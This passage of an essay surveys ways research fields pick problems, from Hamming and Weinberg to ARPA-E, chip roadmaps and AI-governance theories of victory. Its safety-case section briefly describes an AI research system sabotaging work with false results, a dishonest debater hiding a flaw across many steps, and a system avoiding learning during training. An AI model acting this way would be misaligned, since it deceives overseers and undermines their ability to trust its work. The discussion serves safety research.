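Hamming (1986), in *You and Your Research*, recalled asking the chemists he ate lunch with at Bell Labs what the important problems of their field were. After a week or so he asked which important problems they were working on. Later he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important, and after that he had to find somewhere else to eat.

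One of the chemists, Dave McCall, told Hamming in the autumn that he had thought about the question all summer. He hadn't changed his research, but he thought the time was well spent. McCall soon became head of his department and later joined the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming said he never heard of the other chemists again.

This is weak evidence that the question helps, because McCall continued the same research and may already have been the most ambitious person at the table. Hamming also wasn't always good at spotting promise. He would have fired a colleague named Clogston, but John Pierce kept him on, and Clogston went on to invent a new kind of cable and produce a steady stream of good ideas.

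Hamming considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it. He therefore didn't count time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though all three would have enormous consequences. He thought great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them.

By this definition, Wentworth's Alice was right to leave a problem she was making no progress on. But a field may be unable to reach its end state until someone solves a problem that nobody can attack yet. Hamming's list is a partial answer, because someone who has given up on a problem but still remembers it can return to it when circumstances change.

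Hamming also reserved Friday afternoons for large questions, such as how computers would change science. Early in his career, he had sometimes believed that one thing mattered and spent all week on another. He noticed that people who kept their office doors closed got more done, but that ten years later they didn't quite know which problems were worth working on. He admitted he couldn't prove that the closed doors were the cause.

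Hamming based all this on his own observations, mostly of very successful scientists. He was interested in the kind of work that wins Nobel Prizes, so a cancer researcher could answer his question well without ever preventing a death.

### Working backward from a result

Backchaining ties the choice of work more closely to the end state. A researcher lists what the end state requires, then what each of those requirements needs, and so on until they reach something a person could start now.

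In a hypothetical example, a chemist is trying to make a measles vaccine last four days in hot weather instead of two. The end state she wants is a district where no child dies of measles. The disease stops spreading there once 95 percent of children are immune. Health workers reach 80 percent of children, and heat ruins one dose in ten. If every undamaged dose works, 72 percent of children are immune. Preventing all the heat damage would raise this to 80 percent, but measles would still spread.

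So the chemist asks why health workers miss the other fifth of the children. Suppose most of them live several days' travel from a refrigerator. A vaccine that lasted four days without refrigeration would reach a few more of them. Village volunteers could carry one that lasted a month, and they might reach 97 percent. The chemist should now aim for a month, which may require different chemistry. She should also find out whether parents would accept a vaccine from a volunteer, because if they wouldn't, a better vaccine might make little difference.

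Without this exercise, she might have reached her four-day target, published several papers and considered the project a success. But the exercise depends on knowing how measles spreads and why children miss their vaccinations. Alignment researchers often don't know the equivalent facts about their own problem, so they would have to treat a plan made this way as a guess and revise it often. If a plan relies on five independent beliefs, each 80 percent likely to be right, all five will be right only about a third of the time.

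The smallpox campaign shows that planning backward from a goal can work. No study seems to have tested whether researchers who plan this way achieve more than similar researchers who follow their curiosity.

### Weinberg's criteria for choosing between fields

A government also has to decide which fields to support. In a 1963 essay, Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed a way to do this. The essay appears in *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, a National Institutes of Health anthology for officials who manage research.

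Weinberg suggested two criteria that experts within a field could judge: whether the field was ready for rapid progress, and whether its scientists were competent. He added three that came from outside it:

- Technological merit is how much the research helps achieve a worthwhile technical aim.
- Scientific merit is how much it helps neighbouring sciences.
- Social merit is how much it contributes to human welfare and values.

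He thought the external criteria were more important, because society didn't owe scientists support just for doing something well. Government panels usually consisted of specialists who shared the same enthusiasms, so "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". The specialists could say how well someone would do the research, but not why anyone else should want it. He recommended adding people from neighbouring fields to the panels.

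He then assessed five fields:

| Field | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Rapid progress, excellent scientific merit and likely medical benefits | Nothing serious |
| High-energy physics | Excellent people with plenty to discover | Little bearing on other sciences or human welfare, at great cost |
| Nuclear energy | Great technical and social value, and good timing | Nothing serious, though he admitted he was biased |
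| Behavioural sciences | Good people and relevance to all of human life | No clear way to attack the main problems |
| Manned space exploration | Competent people and good equipment | Remote from human affairs and the rest of science |

His judgement of molecular biology has held up very well, but he was much too optimistic about nuclear energy, his own field. He expected that, with a tenth of the effort going into manned space flight, engineers could build reactors within 10 to 15 years that would run on a practically unlimited supply of uranium and thorium. Such reactors are still rare. A panel that included people from other fields, as he advised, might have been more cautious.

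Weinberg knew that people often recognise the value of a discovery only much later. Nobody could have guessed at first that nuclear magnetic resonance would help chemists work out the structure of molecules. He therefore wanted to apply the external criteria only to expensive research and to let competent scientists do cheap research for its own sake.

In *Two Open Letters*, a 1964 exchange with Weinberg, the physicist Victor Weisskopf accepted all three external criteria from Weinberg's essay but disagreed with him on one important point. Forty years later, Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities* returned to the same list. The criteria have clearly been useful for discussion, but that doesn't show that they led to better decisions. They don't tell an official how much weight to give each kind of merit, so two officials could agree on every grade and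 still fund different fields.

In a second essay, Weinberg argued that applied research should compete for money with other ways of reaching the same end. For example, a government that wanted to slow population growth could pay for research on contraceptives or distribute existing ones. People in a field that exists to bring about a result may not welcome this comparison, because more research isn't always the best way to achieve it, as the dispute over tobacco and cancer prevention suggests.

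### The Heilmeier questions

George Heilmeier, the DARPA director who wanted a military customer for speech recognition, devised eight questions that the agency still uses to assess proposed programmes. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* gives the full text. In short, they are:

1. What is the goal, in plain language?
2. How do people do this now, and what holds them back?
3. What is new about the approach, and why should it work?
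4. Who would benefit, and how much difference would it make?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What "exams" will people use to check for success, halfway through and at the end?

Good answers to these questions describe a small end state, a reason to want it and a test for reaching it. The speech understanding programme of the 1970s had a good final test but did not explain well who would benefit. The common task method later gave the field a series of shared tests.

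The list can also leave out a question that matters to a particular agency. ARPA-H, which funds health research in the United States, added one about how cost and ease of use would affect people's access to the results, according to the University of Rochester's *ARPA-H Heilmeier Catechism* (2024).

An exam is useful only if a programme can fail it. The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0* calls the questions an effective framework. But one of the experts on agencies like DARPA whom it asked about failure said that almost no DARPA programme fails scientifically, because all of them achieve something. He would call a programme a failure if an ordinary research funder could have produced the same results with the money. This is a sensible standard, but applying it means guessing what the other funder would have achieved. Another conclusion was that programmes that miss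 their most ambitious goals aren't true failures if they produce something useful. That may be fair to the researchers, but if officials accept any useful result, they can no longer use the final exam to judge whether the programme reached its goal.

### Do DARPA-style agencies work?

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how these agencies operate. Programme managers usually come from universities or industry and stay for three to five years. Each looks for a neglected area, talks to scientists and possible users, and designs a programme around a technical target. The manager then chooses the projects, reviews them every quarter and can cancel them. The funder does the backchaining, planning "right-to-left" from the technology people want to the research it requires.

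In 2010, ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, began a programme on electricity storage. Applicants had to show that their technology could eventually cost $100 per kilowatt-hour, a price that would transform the electricity industry. Companies later adopted the figure as their benchmark, making it a measure of progress for the whole field.

ARPA-E asks outside experts to review proposals, but its managers don't have to follow the reviewers' scores. About half of the projects it funded from 2009 to 2015 would have been rejected if it had chosen by average score. This discretion gives unusual ideas a better chance, but it also makes the results depend heavily on one manager's judgement.

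Azoulay and colleagues think this model suits only some research. They say it needs a mission that people can divide into measurable goals, and that revolutionising our understanding of the brain is not such a mission. They also cite evidence for giving scientists more freedom. Scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute allowed to choose and change their own direction published more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose government grants specified their aims.

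DARPA's reputation isn't good evidence for the Heilmeier questions, either. The agency's most famous achievement, the computer network that led to the internet, began in the 1960s, before Heilmeier arrived. At the time, DARPA relied more on backing the right people than on strict milestones.

Such agencies are also hard to evaluate because they hope for rare, very large successes. One such success can justify many failures, but it may not come before politicians have to decide on the next budget. In the meantime, evaluators look at patents, papers and investment.

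In the latest review of ARPA-E, a National Academies committee found that companies with an award from the agency went on to get more patents and more outside funding than companies whose applications it had rejected (Lowry, 2026, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*). Grist reports that the agency's $4 billion led to more than $20 billion in further funding and over 1,400 patents. After about 40 percent of the grants, other companies entered the same area.

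Managers try to choose the most promising applicants, so the winners might have done better than the losers even without the money. Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone* reports a less favourable result. Anna Goldstein and colleagues compared 25 start-ups from the agency's first group with 1,262 other clean technology start-ups of the same age. ARPA-E's companies were no more successful than those that had never applied, judging by survival, venture capital, acquisitions and stock market listings. But the agency chooses risky technologies, which may take longer to succeed, and Goldstein still thought it was doing its job.

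Neither comparison measures progress toward the agency's legal goals, which include reducing emissions and energy imports. A company can attract investors without doing either. The National Academies (2026) also disclosed that ARPA-E paid for the review and that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One advised an investment firm that had invested in companies funded by ARPA-E, and the other supervised people who were receiving ARPA-E funding.

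The committee found signs of drift inside ARPA-E. Over time, the agency had hired more managers late in their careers or from national laboratories, and fewer with experience only in industry. The committee recommended performance measures that reward risk, and better reports on what people had learned from projects that missed their milestones.

Steven Chu, the physicist who set up ARPA-E as energy secretary, tried to prevent drift in individual projects. In *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?* (Grove, 2026), he explains that a project may need four things to work, and one or two of these are crucial. Researchers tend to start with the parts sure to succeed because they want a good progress report. ARPA-E wanted them to attempt the crucial parts instead.

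Suppose each of the four parts costs $1 million. Three are almost certain to work and the fourth has a 20 percent chance. A team that leaves the hard part until last can report after spending $3 million that it is three quarters finished, though the project will probably still fail. If the team starts with the hard part, it will usually discover the failure after spending $1 million.

Chu's agency stopped funding a project if its crucial part failed, but didn't hold the failure against the scientists when they next applied. This policy would help people like Alice, who try something difficult and honestly report that they are stuck. It is one of the few remedies that directly address the selection process, though a manager still has to recognise which part is crucial.

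Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (Aria) has a similar model. Its leaders believe that a success on the scale of ChatGPT would be obvious, but until then they look at new research communities, new technologies and investment as signs of progress. They can already point to 15 new companies. Terence Kealey, a critic of government research funding, told Grove that DARPA has resisted audits and that nobody knows whether it sped up technology. He also worries that agencies like Aria replace private spending rather than add to it. The number of new companies can't settle either question without a comparison.

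### The semiconductor roadmap

Researchers across an industry can also plan together. In the early 1990s, chipmakers began writing a shared roadmap to keep their manufacturing on pace with Moore's law, the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. According to NIST's *PML Leadership Prominent Throughout Newly Released ITRS* (2014), the roadmap set out what the industry would need over the next 15 years and where existing technology would fall short.

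*International Technology Roadmaps* describes an early American edition of the semiconductor roadmap that ran to 2007. Hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government wrote a separate plan for each major technology that chipmakers would need. Later editions had tables of requirements for each coming year, with red cells where nobody yet knew a solution that would work in a factory. Researchers could see which unsolved problem would stop the industry, and roughly when.

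No company had to follow the roadmap, but many had reason to. A chip factory needs machines and materials from many suppliers, and a better machine for printing circuits is of little use until the chemicals it needs are ready. A supplier whose machine is ready two years too early or too late may find no buyers. The roadmap gave everyone the same dates to aim for, and chipmakers could try to get ahead of their rivals by beating those dates.

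American companies already had some practice working together. Azoulay and colleagues write that in 1987, when US chipmakers were planning to buy most of their equipment from Japanese suppliers, 14 of them formed a joint research organisation. The government contributed $100 million a year for five years.

The roadmap became international in the late 1990s, and its last edition came out in 2016. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* (2016) still described the roadmap's purpose as finding obstacles so that people could overcome them together. But HPCwire reported that the roadmap's contributors expected shrinking transistors in the usual way to stop making economic sense in 2021. Manufacturers would then have to build upward, with vertical transistors and several layers of circuits. Only a few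 companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips, and they could plan directly with their suppliers without sharing their plans more widely.

The simplest measure of progress had also become unreliable. The name of each generation of chips once roughly matched the size of a feature on the chip, but manufacturers kept giving new generations smaller numbers after this was no longer true. Customers cared about speed, cost and power use. A successor, IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*, began in 2016 and covers complete systems as well as their components.

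Chips improved enormously while the roadmap existed, but they had also improved quickly for decades before it. Nobody knows how much slower the industry would have been without the roadmap. Chipmakers also had two big advantages over alignment researchers. They could measure each step, and customers would pay for it even if the next step never came.

### How astronomers rank their telescopes

Astronomers use a similar method even though their field has no end state. About every ten years since the 1960s, the US National Academies have asked a committee of scientists to gather proposals from across the field and rank the most important projects. NASA and Congress take these decadal surveys seriously. Astronomers whose projects lose still have a reason to support the list, because politicians are more likely to fund a field that doesn't argue in public.

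The top-ranked project in the 2001 survey was a space telescope with an estimated cost of about $1 billion. It became the James Webb Space Telescope, which launched in 2021 and cost about $10 billion. The telescope works very well, but it took money and time from other projects. The 2010 survey committee commissioned independent cost estimates, and the 2021 committee recommended that NASA develop the technology for its next major space telescope before committing to build it.

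Decadal surveys show that researchers can agree on priorities for years at a time and improve how they reach agreement. Agreement is easier for astronomers because they need a few very expensive instruments that many of them can share. Alignment researchers can mostly work on their own projects, so they have less reason to accept a ranking that puts their work last.

### Theories of victory for AI governance

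People who work on AI governance need to agree on more than a list of projects, because their plans can undermine one another. The research group Convergence Analysis recommends that they borrow the idea of a theory of victory from military planning. It compares this to chess, where a beginner would find it easier to learn one safe arrangement of pieces and aim for that than to memorise every trap an opponent might set in the opening.

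Convergence Analysis proposes criteria for the end state, for the strategy and for the theory as a whole:

- The end state must keep the risk of existential catastrophe negligible for a very long time. As an example, the group suggests an expected time to failure of several hundreds or thousands of years.
- It must leave people free to change their minds about the future. A permanent dictatorship would fail this test even if it prevented extinction.
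- The strategy must be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop at once.
- It must tell people what to do, which rules out waiting for a lucky technical obstacle.
- The theory must work in all plausible scenarios, for example whether advanced AI comes soon or late and whether it is easy or hard to control.

The standard for time to failure is looser than it sounds. If the risk is the same every year and the expected time to failure is 500 years, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is

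1 − e^(−100/500) ≈ 0.18

Few people would call 18 percent negligible. With an expected time of 5,000 years, the chance falls to about 2 percent.

No single plan is likely to work in every scenario, so the group expects a good theory to include several plans and conditions for choosing between them. Until people know which theory is best, the group suggests favouring work that would help with more than one, such as raising public awareness. If there is little such work, people may have to commit to one theory or a few compatible ones.

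The group discusses three candidates:

| | End state | Strategy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Nobody builds AI beyond an agreed limit | International agreements and control over computing power | Any country or company could gain a great deal by breaking the rules |
| "AI Leviathan" | One AI system, or one agency with advanced AI, stops everyone else from building dangerous systems | The first to develop such AI sets it up, or several powers do so together | A mistake in its design might be permanent |
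| Defensive acceleration | Defensive uses of AI stay ahead of offensive ones | Governments pay for defensive technology and restrict offensive technology | People often can't tell in advance which side a technology will help |

Two of these resemble proposals for controlling nuclear weapons. In the 1940s Albert Einstein and, for a while, Edward Teller argued for a world government. Niels Bohr tried to arrange cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid an arms race, but failed after a disastrous meeting with Winston Churchill. Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, even if that took one or two short wars. Einstein thought such a war would leave Europe in ruins.

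Governments adopted none of these plans and came to rely on deterrence. Convergence Analysis says deterrence fails its criteria because it depends on leaders behaving rationally. Yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This may have been luck, but it shows that people can survive for decades without a satisfactory theory of victory.

The comparison has other limits. Nuclear weapons have one purpose, while AI could also cure diseases and make people richer, so giving it up would mean losing more benefits. Thieves can copy an AI model much more easily than a bomb, but AI can also help defenders. A developer could also lose control of its AI, which gives even a selfish government some reason not to race.

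Readers raised several objections. One argued that military theories of victory come from studying what failed in earlier wars, and that AI has no such history. The same reader pointed out that Soviet spies had helped end the American nuclear monopoly, expected AI secrets to leak too, and thought attackers always have the advantage in software. The group replied that Russell's plan relied on threats rather than secrecy, and that a country with very advanced AI might be able to protect it from attackers without such AI.

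Another reader suggested that a few powers might keep the peace by deterring one another. Someone replied that this wouldn't last, because each would keep trying to build better AI. One reader objected to the moratorium because, as algorithms improve, an ordinary laptop might eventually run a dangerous model, so a permanent ban would have to cover personal computers as well as data centres. The same reader thought that controlling data centres might be enough for a pause of 10 or 20 years.

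That makes a temporary halt look much more practical than a permanent one, but a temporary halt isn't an end state.

Convergence Analysis asks organisations to say which theory they prefer, publicly when appropriate, but doesn't choose between the candidates itself. This could reveal conflicts, since some readers think work on defensive acceleration would get in the way of an AI Leviathan. There is no evidence yet that stating a preference would change what organisations do. Many could say they are raising awareness, which fits several theories, and go on measuring their success by the size of their audience.

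### Safety cases as a source of research problems

Some technical researchers start with a smaller goal than making the world safe, which is to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They do this with a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. Researchers can write the argument before they have the evidence and treat each gap as a research problem.

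In 2025 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did this for debate, the method on which Wentworth's Bob was working. They imagined an AI company that uses an AI system to do research, and asked how the company could know that the system wasn't sabotaging the work with false results. Their argument needs four claims to be true:

1. Training has made the system good at debate.
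2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The system stays honest while the company is using it.
4. The company can tolerate the few errors that remain.

A known problem with the claim that good debaters are honest is that a dishonest debater might divide a false argument into so many steps that its opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. Later in 2025, researchers proposed a new form of debate to deal with this. The claim about training raises the question of whether a system could avoid learning something by never trying it during training.

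A mathematician can work on one of these problems without following the whole argument, and the institute hoped to involve specialists from other fields this way. Besides looking at papers, funders could ask which claim a project supports and whether that claim has become more believable. Bob could use such an argument to show that his results matter, or find out that they don't.

But people can leave a necessary claim out of a safety case, just as they can leave a step out of any plan. This safety case also assumes that debate is worth pursuing, so researchers can't use it to decide whether to work on something else. Even a perfect safety case for one system wouldn't establish who should control that system or what the company should do with the research.

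### A separate community for hard problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth proposes recruiting physicists into a mostly separate community, which would change who judges the work. He wants colleagues there to notice and reward progress on the hardest problems. He thinks such a community may form by itself if enough physicists join the field, but that more of their own conferences and other meeting places would speed this up.

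The earlier example of hard and easy problems shows why this might work. In that example, work on hard problems shrank unless more than half of the evaluators saw the value of a hard result. If only a fifth of a field's members see it, they would be outvoted in the field as a whole but could easily be the majority in a community of their own.

A separate community would also need its own money. If the same funders compared both communities every year, the separate one would probably look unproductive. Funders could promise support for five or ten years, but they would then find it harder to stop if the work made no progress.

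Separation would also remove some useful critics. Weinberg wanted outsiders on every panel because specialists tend to overrate their own subject, and Smolin complained that string theorists had become too alike. A separate community could reduce this loss by inviting sceptics to review its work every few years. So far the main evidence for the proposal is Wentworth's impression that people at one conference on alignment theory were making progress on hard problems.

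### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it could fix | Evidence so far | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming's question | One person's goal | Stories from one laboratory | People abandon problems that they can't attack yet |
| Backchaining | Method | It went well for smallpox, but nobody seems to have compared it with other ways of choosing work | One false belief can ruin the plan |
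| Weinberg's criteria | A funder's goals | He was right about molecular biology and too hopeful about nuclear energy | Judges favour their own fields or miss benefits that come much later |
| Heilmeier questions and active managers | Goal and measure, within a programme | ARPA-E's companies did better than rejected applicants, but no better than companies that never applied | Officials set exams that nobody can fail, or neglect goals that they can't measure |
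| Technical roadmaps | Method and measure | Chips improved quickly with a roadmap, but also before it | The measure wears out, or companies stop sharing their plans |
| Decadal surveys | Priorities among goals | US astronomers have used them since the 1960s, and funders take them seriously | The top project costs far more than anyone expected |
| Theories of victory | Goal and method | None yet | Organisations name a theory but don't change their work |
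| Safety cases | Method and measure, for one system | Researchers have found specific problems and begun to work on them | The argument omits something necessary |
| A separate community | Method, by changing who judges the work | One person's impression of a conference | Members share the same mistakes and hear too little criticism |
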